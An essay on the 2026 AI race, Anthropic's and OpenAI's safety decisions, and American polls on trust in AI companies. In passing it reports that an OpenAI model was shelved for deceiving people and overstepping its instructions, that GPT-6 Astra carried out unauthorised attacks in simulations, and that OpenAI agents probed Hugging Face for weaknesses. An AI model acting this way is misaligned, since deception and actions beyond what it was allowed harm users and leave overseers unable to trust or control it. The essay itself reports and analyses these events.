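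This argument leaves out the company's effect on its rivals. Suppose the company has a one in three chance of finishing first, and the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it wins. If it drops out, a rival wins and the chance is 60%. If it stays, the race is more crowded, and the rivals may hurry and become less safe. The overall chance is then a third of 80% plus two thirds of the rivals' new chance, which comes to 60% if the rivals' chance falls to 50%. So if the company's presence pushes its rivals' chance below 50%, everyone would be safer without it.

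People who fear AI have started new companies to build it more carefully, and each company has added a competitor. Fear of what Google might build helped OpenAI recruit its first scientists, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to be more careful. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and announced his own AI company that July.

An individual engineer can make a different argument for staying, that the company would fill the job within weeks and resigning would change nothing. That argument is awkward for a safety researcher, because if the company could replace them that easily, staying wouldn't achieve much either.

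Safety researchers have a better reason to keep building AI, because they need frontier models to study. Bengio concedes that insiders have "vastly more information and resources than the public does". But he objects that safety work doesn't slow the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of releasing the next model. Successful alignment work can also remove a reason to wait, since a model that reliably does what users ask is a better product.

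Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. He still thinks that "humanity may not survive this transition", as he wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Evaluators like METR now see far more than outsiders once did, though still less than staff do. When METR examined Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, it got benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). But Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

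Insiders also hope to influence how other companies develop AI. Dario Amodei has built Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", on this hope. In the second of his pacing essays, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

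Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) responds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the first race doesn't make up for the second, because even the best safety practices available are "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, so rivals may get an exaggerated idea of how much it matters.

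Employees who tried to influence their companies have had mixed results. Jan Leike could not get enough computing power for his safety team at OpenAI, and David Robinson left after writing 12 of the company's launch reports. But in September OpenAI cancelled a launch after its safety staff found problems.

The last reason is that AI could do a great deal of good. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei wrote in his September essay that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On that view, people die for every year AI is delayed. The objection is that a disaster would kill more. About 60 million people die each year, so a one-year delay would lose about that many lives even if AI abolished death. If the delay cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, counting only people alive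 today, and so would be worth it.

That assumes the benefits arrive a year late. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy argues that they might never arrive, because investment drives much of AI's progress and investors who are scared off may not return. He considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. His argument seems too pessimistic about investment, given how much money has gone into AI since 2022, and only someone who values distant future generations very highly would accept the extinction risk for that reason.

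### Bengio's case for leaving

Bengio addressed his essay of 8 October to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He does not accuse them of bad faith, because he thinks that he once made the same mistake himself. For years he played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" to carry on with work he loved. ChatGPT ended that. (He doesn't mention shares, but an employee with millions of dollars vesting next spring has one more thing they need to believe.)

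He argues that staying hasn't worked. Safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate AI in time. He also rejects the idea that the United States must get to self-improving AI before China, and each American company's belief that only it would use such AI morally. He reads the evidence as showing that neither country nor any of the companies is ready to build AI safely, which would mean it hardly matters who wins.

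Bengio is hard on the chief executives. A week earlier he had briefed the UN Security Council on recent incidents with AI agents, and Sam Altman and Amodei gave speeches he called "very similar to mine". Altman told the council that "we have a choice in front of us". Bengio replied that the heads of the big companies don't act as if they believe they have a choice.

Bengio has an interest too. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and the essay partly recruits for it. That gives people who leave somewhere to go, but it also means they would be joining another organisation that thinks it can build advanced AI more safely than everyone else. (LawZero has no shareholders, and the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work that month, so it faces different pressures.)

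The weak point in his appeal is that the most worried people would be the ones to answer it, leaving less worried colleagues to decide when a model is safe. OpenAI had already lost about half of its AGI safety staff by August 2024, by Daniel Kokotajlo's count, and the company didn't slow down. It also matters which jobs people leave, because losing a pretraining researcher like Coxon means fewer people making models more capable, while losing an alignment researcher means fewer people checking them.

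Evan Hubinger, who stayed, says that "Anthropic is trying its best", and Amodei made the fullest case for carrying on in his November essay. He wrote that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes "it is possible to build AI safely". He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He and Bengio directly disagree about the facts. But Hubinger has also admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so the belief that AI can be built safely is still mostly a hope.

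One person who resigns gives up a salary and perhaps changes nothing. But nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed the July statement within a day, and the company could not ignore them if they threatened to resign together.

### The race as a game

Benton writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because "the cost of falling behind is too high". A table shows how this can happen even when everyone involved is afraid. Companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

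| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both companies like a joint slowdown best. A does better by matching B, since it gets 4 rather than 3 by slowing down if B slows down, and 2 rather than 1 by racing if B races. So if each company expects the other to race, both will race and get 2 instead of 4.

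Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. It is easier to escape than the prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Axios used. The table would show a prisoner's dilemma if the 3 were a 5, because racing alone would then beat slowing down together. Each company would race even if it were certain the other would slow down, and only an enforced agreement could help.

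The right number depends on what the company's leaders believe. A leader who thinks haste could kill everyone should prefer a joint slowdown to winning alone, while one who mostly wants the market should prefer winning. So if chief executives mean what they say about extinction, they are in the easier game, and mutual reassurance might be enough to get them to slow down together.

Let *p* be A's confidence that B will slow down. Slowing down gives A an average payoff of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better when *p* is above one half. Verification raises *p* because a company that can inspect its rival's training runs, or trust someone else to, doesn't have to guess whether the rival is slowing down.

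More rivals make it harder. Anthropic has at least four in the United States: OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI. If a single racer is enough to spoil the slowdown, and each decides independently, Anthropic would need to be about 84% sure of each one to be half sure of all four. That is a lot to ask when Mark Zuckerberg has publicly complained about his rivals' "doom". (The companies wouldn't really decide independently. Each is more likely to slow down if it sees the others doing so, which helps.)

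Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so they could slow down for perhaps that long without losing the lead. A domestic agreement to slow down might be enough if making superintelligence safe takes a few extra months, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it will take many years. His forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, then negotiate an international slowdown. The group would have the United States resume only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

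The numbers in the table also depend on the assumption that it matters who wins. A gets 2 if both race, but only 1 if it stops and lets B win. If Bengio is right that nobody can yet build superintelligence safely, those two numbers should be nearly the same, because A's superintelligence would be about as likely to kill everyone as B's. A would then have little reason to race, even if B won't stop. Companies that keep racing are betting that their own AI would be safer.

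### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. That seems fair as far as the race goes, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

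The delay looks much smaller as protection against a dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic held up one training run but didn't stop its research. Its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the delayed run will presumably use them.

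In the same essay Amodei promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also estimated what such waits would achieve. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

| Step | What it would delay | Median or estimated delay |
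|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
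| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

These estimates aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI progress speeds up. They explain that a wait achieves so little because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei hoped in September that pacing might provide "even an extra year or two". On these estimates, the wait he wants to make law would gain about four months.

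The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, Häggström thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h. After the second, he revised that figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up by the delay. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares, by then publicly traded, rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors clearly didn't think the delay would ruin the company. Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, wondered if Anthropic was giving up anything at all, since it might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages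 of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that if so, somebody inside would probably blow the whistle. Amodei has also begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and they ought to be able to find out.

The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic once pledged to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks, and later removed the pledge. This suggests some caution about voluntary commitments. Amodei now says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. But that decision would depend on the beliefs of the company's leaders, who have a strong incentive to keep believing that safe AI is possible.

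### OpenAI's shelved model

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly in alignment tests. The model deceived people more than earlier models did, and was more inclined to overstep its instructions to finish a task.

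In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for cancelling the launch. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. A company that cared only about sales would probably have found a way to call the tests inconclusive, so the cancellation is better evidence than any speech that OpenAI's safety staff can stop a launch.

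It is weaker evidence that OpenAI is slowing down. The company said it would build later versions on the same base model, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Users waited only weeks. Meanwhile, people could already use the older GPT-6 Astra, even though the UK's AI Security Institute had found that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

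Jackson's larger complaint is that OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. He calls relying on companies to keep deciding well "idiotic", because companies that are behind have the most to gain from ignoring a bad result. Amodei has expressed a similar concern in general terms, warning in November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

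### What Anthropic told the public about its speed

The third action concerns candour, which is much easier for a company than slowing down. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

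The public sentence was literally true but misleading, because "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests that the company had some distance to go. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

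Most of the METR team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The gap between the two estimates is a reason to be cautious about insiders' impressions, because people who feel 12 times faster may well overestimate how close the company is to losing control of the process.

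Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That explanation is consistent with fear of a race, which publishing ways to speed up research would make worse, but also with a wish to protect commercial secrets. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, gave both reasons and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

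A San Diego television station pointed to the contradiction when it ran AP's report (2026) on METR's findings under the headline "Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls". Steven Sinofsky had already made the same point about the bosses who signed the July statement, saying they could just stop.

### Two ways to read the deeds

On the favourable reading, Anthropic and OpenAI are acting as companies worried about extinction should in a stag hunt, where everyone does best if all cooperate but anyone who cooperates alone loses out. They keep building AI because they expect a less careful rival to take their place if they stop. They also ask for rules that would bind everyone and take small steps alone to show good faith. Anthropic, for example, gave METR more access than METR had expected and let it publish criticism, and OpenAI cancelled a product it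 could have sold.

On the unfavourable reading, both companies take only precautions that require them to give up almost nothing. Their delays last weeks, and they always leave binding rules for later. Each company can also use the fear to justify racing, by saying that it would be irresponsible to leave superintelligence to the other.

The delays don't show whether a company is sincere, because a sincere company that feared its rivals and a cynical one that wanted good publicity would both choose a delay of about six weeks. Candour is a better test, and Anthropic's record there is mixed. It gave the public a more comfortable estimate than the franker one it gave METR, though it did not have to slow down to write "roughly two" in August.

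The companies do act on the fear, but so far only where doing so doesn't threaten their competitive position. Some of their employees are right that this is better than nothing, but it is far less than you would expect from an organisation whose head of alignment science thinks there is a more than 10% chance that everyone will be dead within a decade.

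## How much do people trust AI companies, and have the warnings changed that?

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. About three weeks after Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger posted their warnings, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 24% of adults had a lot of trust or some trust in them, 29% had "not so much", and 45% had none.

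Trust in AI companies was low before September too. No pollster seems to have asked the same question about trust in AI companies both before and after 8 September, so the effect of the warnings on trust is unmeasured. The nearest substitute is a repeated question about whether AI will do more harm than good, and the answers barely changed.

### Ability, goodwill and honesty

The idea that trust rests on beliefs about ability, goodwill and honesty comes largely from a 1995 paper by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They called the third belief integrity, which includes fairness as well as honesty. They stressed that trusting someone means being willing to be vulnerable to what that person does, even if you can't monitor or control them, and that some people trust more readily than others.

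Mayer and his co-authors distinguished trusting someone from relying on them. People will rely on something they don't much trust if a mistake would do them little harm. In March, 51% of Americans said they had used AI to research topics they were curious about, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time, according to an earlier Quinnipiac University poll also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So ChatGPT's popularity is poor evidence that people trust OpenAI.

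Ability also depends on the task, since an AI company can be very good at making models more capable and bad at controlling them. Someone who believes Hubinger's post will probably trust him more. They may also think Anthropic is more honest but less competent, and conclude that AI is more powerful than they had thought. Someone who thinks the post is marketing will see both Hubinger and Anthropic as less honest, and won't change their mind about AI.

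A pollster who asks "How much do you trust Anthropic?" gets a single answer that combines all of this. The first person might give the same answer as before the post if their higher opinion of the company's honesty cancelled out their lower opinion of its ability. So an unchanged trust score after the warnings wouldn't prove that people had ignored them.

A few surveys do separate the beliefs. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 about generative AI, which produces text and images. While 48.8% at least somewhat agreed that these systems can produce reliable content, only 28.9% agreed that they are designed to operate in the public's best interest, and 24.5% that they are transparent about how they produce content. These questions are about the systems, but answers to the one about the public's interest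 partly reflect what people think of the makers.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* also found that people's most common positive associations with American AI companies were about usefulness. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76% thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. People seem to give the industry more credit for ability than for goodwill or openness. A warning that AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone reinforces their already stronger belief in the industry's ability, and gives them no reason to think better of its intentions.

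### Many people think the warnings are sincere

Between 13 and 15 September, the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico about AI leaders' warnings that the technology could kill humanity. About half thought the leaders genuinely believe this, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The marketing explanation is common among commentators.

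Half of the public thinks the leaders are sincere, but only 24% trusts them. This suggests that at least a quarter of the public thinks they are sincere but doesn't trust them, though that is a rough minimum because the two polls used different samples and described the leaders slightly differently. The two views are consistent, because if someone says their work might kill you and then carries on with it, believing them is a good reason to trust them less.

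The Politico question was about leaders. People might well judge an employee who resigned more kindly than a chief executive who stayed, but the poll didn't measure this.

### Trust in AI is not trust in the companies

Many headlines about "trust in AI" come from questions about the technology, and the answers depend a lot on what people are asked to trust it with. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 13–16 February, 35% of Americans trusted AI a fair amount or a great deal (YouGov, 2026). Six weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults about particular tasks, and 32% trusted AI to make unbiased decisions but only 23% trusted it to make ethical ones.

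The highest figure comes from Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which reports that 46% of respondents had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. The Rutgers-led National AI Opinion Monitor surveyed 5,154 adults online between 5 July and 1 August. The researchers filled quotas from people who take online surveys instead of drawing names at random (a nonprobability sample), so the exact level is somewhat uncertain.

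The overall figure had barely changed since late 2024, but confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The monitor doesn't establish why, but Donald Trump won the presidency around the time of the earlier survey and has promoted AI since, so some people's answers probably reflect how they feel about who is in power.

Anthropic, itself an AI company, paid for the largest survey about AI companies (Anthropic, 2026). YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. Independent experts got 43%, international bodies and the federal government 20% each, and state and local government 19%.

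With so many respondents, the margin of sampling error is only 0.6 points, so the 15% isn't due to chance. But it is a narrow measure of trust, because someone could trust OpenAI to make a good and reasonably safe product and still not want it to decide the future of the technology. The low scores for government also suggest that some of the distrust is of large institutions in general.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 17–23 February, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, as University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports. For the government's ability to regulate AI, the figure was 67%. People therefore have slightly more confidence in companies than in the government to do their own jobs well, even though companies do slightly worse when people say who should decide about AI.

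Gallup's question differs from the others because it covers every business that uses AI, from banks to hospitals. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), by Gallup and Bentley University, found that 27% of respondents trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

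Many young Americans also distrust individual AI executives. More than three in four of those aged 18 to 34 said in August that they didn't trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% distrusted Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, according to a CNBC and Generation Lab survey reported in The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Amodei, the executive best known for warning about AI, did slightly worse than the other two, including the one who complains about his rivals' "doom". But the gap is only about five points, and the survey didn't test what caused it, so it would be rash to blame the warnings.

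| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Trust in what? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The technology** | | | | |
| YouGov (Economist) | 13–16 February 2026 | US adults | AI in general | 35% a fair amount or a great deal |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 adults | Information from AI | 21% most or almost all of the time |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adults | AI making ethical decisions | 23% a fair amount or a great deal |
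| Rutgers University | 5 July–1 August 2026 | 5,154 adults | AI acting in the public interest | 46% confident |
| **The companies** | | | | |
| Anthropic (YouGov) | 1 November–11 December 2025 | 51,993 people aged 16+ | AI companies deciding how AI is developed and used | 15% trust them |
| Pew (reported by the University of Georgia) | 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | US companies developing AI responsibly | 59% little or no confidence |
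| Gallup and Bentley | 2026 | US adults | Businesses using AI responsibly | 27% a lot or some |
| Generation Lab (reported by The News International) | August 2026 | Ages 18–34 | Amodei acting responsibly with AI | More than 75% distrust him |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some |

Americans are unusually wary. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares surveys from more than 30 countries and finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans expect less from AI and are more sceptical. One of the report's sources, a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024, found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, including about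 three in five people in emerging economies and two in five in advanced ones. These figures measure trust in governments and the technology, not the companies, and they predate the 2026 warnings. Hubinger and Coxon posted their warnings in English on an American platform, so the warnings have quite possibly had no effect on trust in countries such as Indonesia.

### Before and after 8 September

Quinnipiac asked one relevant question in both March and September: whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" went from 55% to 53%, and the share answering "more good" was 34% both times.

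The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll's was about the same, the margin on the *change* between them is

√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points.

The true change was therefore probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. That range rules out a surge of pessimism in September, but not a small increase. The surge came earlier, when the share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% by March 2026, months before Coxon resigned.

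This is weak evidence about trust because the question is about daily life. A person could decide in September that AI might kill everyone by 2036 and still expect it to be useful for everyday tasks until then.

A modest effect on trust would also be hard to detect in an ordinary poll. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of adults heard about the warnings and a tenth of them stopped trusting AI companies as a result. National trust would drop by four points. A drop that size would matter politically, but it is smaller than the 4.7-point margin of error, so a pollster couldn't distinguish it from noise.

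Polls about extinction risk can't show whether concern has grown, because each one used wording that was easier to agree with than the last. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of 1,770 adults in an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov survey thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the mid-September Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could truthfully answer "not likely", "a moderate risk" and "very concerned". The Yahoo News/YouGov survey does show that about half of Americans already thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity almost a year before Coxon's thread.

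The polls on the speed of AI development are also hard to compare. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In October, 64% told an AP-NORC poll that it was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). These similar figures don't show that opinion was stable, because 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. Pew's figure would probably have been higher if its undecided respondents had been forced to choose.

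Comparing polls on similar questions can produce a false trend, even when they come from the same pollster. In an Economist/YouGov poll in early May, 71% said AI was moving too fast. Less than three weeks later, YouGov (2026) reported results from a similar question, and only Democrats reached 71%, with Republicans at 66% and independents at 59%.

The best long series is Pew's question about whether AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited:

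| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 (slightly different wording) | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

Nearly all of the increase happened in the first half of 2023, so press reports that concern is "up sharply" since 2021 are correct but make the rise sound recent. Geoffrey Hinton left Google and the heads of three frontier companies signed the statement on extinction during those months, so the first big round of warnings may have frightened people. But ordinary people also first tried ChatGPT then, and these figures can't separate the two effects. The resignations from OpenAI in 2024 made no visible difference, and Pew has not yet published survey results from after September 2026.

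Two other projects have a baseline that would allow a fair comparison. Anthropic says it will repeat its survey regularly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in February and March. Reinterviewing the same people is better than drawing a new sample, because a change in the result can't come from having asked different people.

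Even a perfect before-and-after comparison would show the effect of everything that happened that autumn, not just the warnings. On the day Politico released its poll, The Express Tribune ran a story saying that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main breach. Someone who lost trust in OpenAI that week may have been reacting to what its agents did, and may never have heard of Coxon.

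Coxon's thread had about 115 million views, but attention isn't trust. People also look at things that amuse them or annoy them.

### What experiments can isolate

Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning because researchers decide at random who sees it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used this method in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They tested a complaint that Emily Bender and others have made about the industry, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems such as bias and misinformation. In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, and then asked how concerned they were about different risks.

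Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. People remained much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read.

This is good evidence that the distraction complaint is wrong about ordinary readers, though it could still be true of legislators, whose time is short. It also shows that warnings can change beliefs about AI, at least for the few minutes between reading a headline and answering a questionnaire. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about risks, not trust in companies, and they did not set out to compare speakers.

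Older research suggests that the speaker could matter a great deal. In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students an interview in which either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal argued about how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, which was against his own interest.

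This effect may not apply directly to AI employees who warn about their own product. The students could see at once that tougher courts would be bad for a criminal, but the public disagrees about whether a warning of extinction is bad for an AI company. The effect should be strong among the half of Americans who think AI leaders mean their warnings, and weak or even reversed among the quarter who think the warnings are marketing.

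Researchers could easily design a direct test. They would attribute the same warning, at random, to a chief executive, a current employee, someone who had just resigned or a university scientist, then ask separately about the speaker's honesty, the power of AI and trust in the company. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in trust from 24% to 19%, they would need about 1,050 people for each of the four versions, or about 4,200 in all, which is well under half the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The study would measure the effect of reading one warning once, which may fade within days, so it would complement a repeated national survey but not replace one.

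### How firm are these opinions?

People will answer a question about AI companies even if they have hardly thought about them. In June, only 51% of the 1,690 adults in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) had heard of Claude, including 59% of those under 30, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. Two months later, more than three-quarters of young adults said they distrusted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Some of them must have been judging AI bosses in general, which is a real attitude but probably not a response to anything Amodei has said.

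People also know little about AI. The Rutgers-led team asked people whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, and the average score was 48%. People who use AI daily scored 49%, although 82% of them thought they understood the basics.

Extinction also isn't most people's main worry about AI, even when they say it concerns them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing it autonomously. In Anthropic's survey, 64% worried about job losses, and people picked criminal use and surveillance more often than AI "going rogue". For 17 of the 20 harms listed, most people said they weren't worried. So a warning about losing control of AI may not change trust in the companies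 because many people are judging them on something else.

Poll results about AI depend as much on the answers offered as on the subject of the question. Gallup found that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac found 55%. Gallup asked about society and let people say "equal amounts", which 52% did. Quinnipiac asked about daily life and offered no middle answer. People can therefore present the public as hostile or undecided by choosing which poll to cite.

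Campaign groups can go further and choose the questions. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults from the autumn of 2025. Its sample size and margin of error are ordinary. But the report covers risks and benefits, then the likelihood of various outcomes, before who should control development and people's overall position. If the questionnaire ran in the same order, respondents spent several minutes thinking about what could go wrong and right before giving their overall view, which most people don't do in normal life.

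Companies have the same freedom, so it counts in Anthropic's favour that it published a survey in which AI companies ranked last. But publishing the result wasn't entirely against its interest, because Anthropic used the same announcement to promote its own proposals for AI regulation.

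## How did AI companies' treatment of mathematicians and other scientists affect trust?

Most people who answer polls about AI companies have never dealt with one, but many mathematicians did in 2026. AI companies solved famous problems in mathematics, presented the proofs as a sign of how capable their models had become, and left academics to work out what the proofs meant. Thousands of mathematicians protested. No pollster seems to have measured their trust in the companies before and after, so the evidence is what they signed, what they wrote and whom they were still willing to work with.

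### The complaint before September

On 2 June 2026, 16 researchers published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics after eight months of work, according to *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches*. The idea came from a meeting of around 60 researchers and policymakers at Leiden University the previous autumn. Its main recommendations, according to Scientific American, are that mathematicians disclose their use of AI, that every paper go through peer review, and that public funding and legal help narrow the gap between universities and companies. TNW's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* reports that the declaration also objects to AI companies using published research without consent. The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medal, endorsed it. The declaration soon had more than 1,500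 signatures, according to Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*.

Ilka Agricola, a supporter of the declaration who chairs the union's publishing committee, saw "fantastic possibilities" in AI as an honest research assistant, but thought most of what was going on was "a total mess where science itself is under attack" (IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*). Others already distrusted the companies' motives. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write the declaration, said AI companies were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). SpaceX and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at the time.

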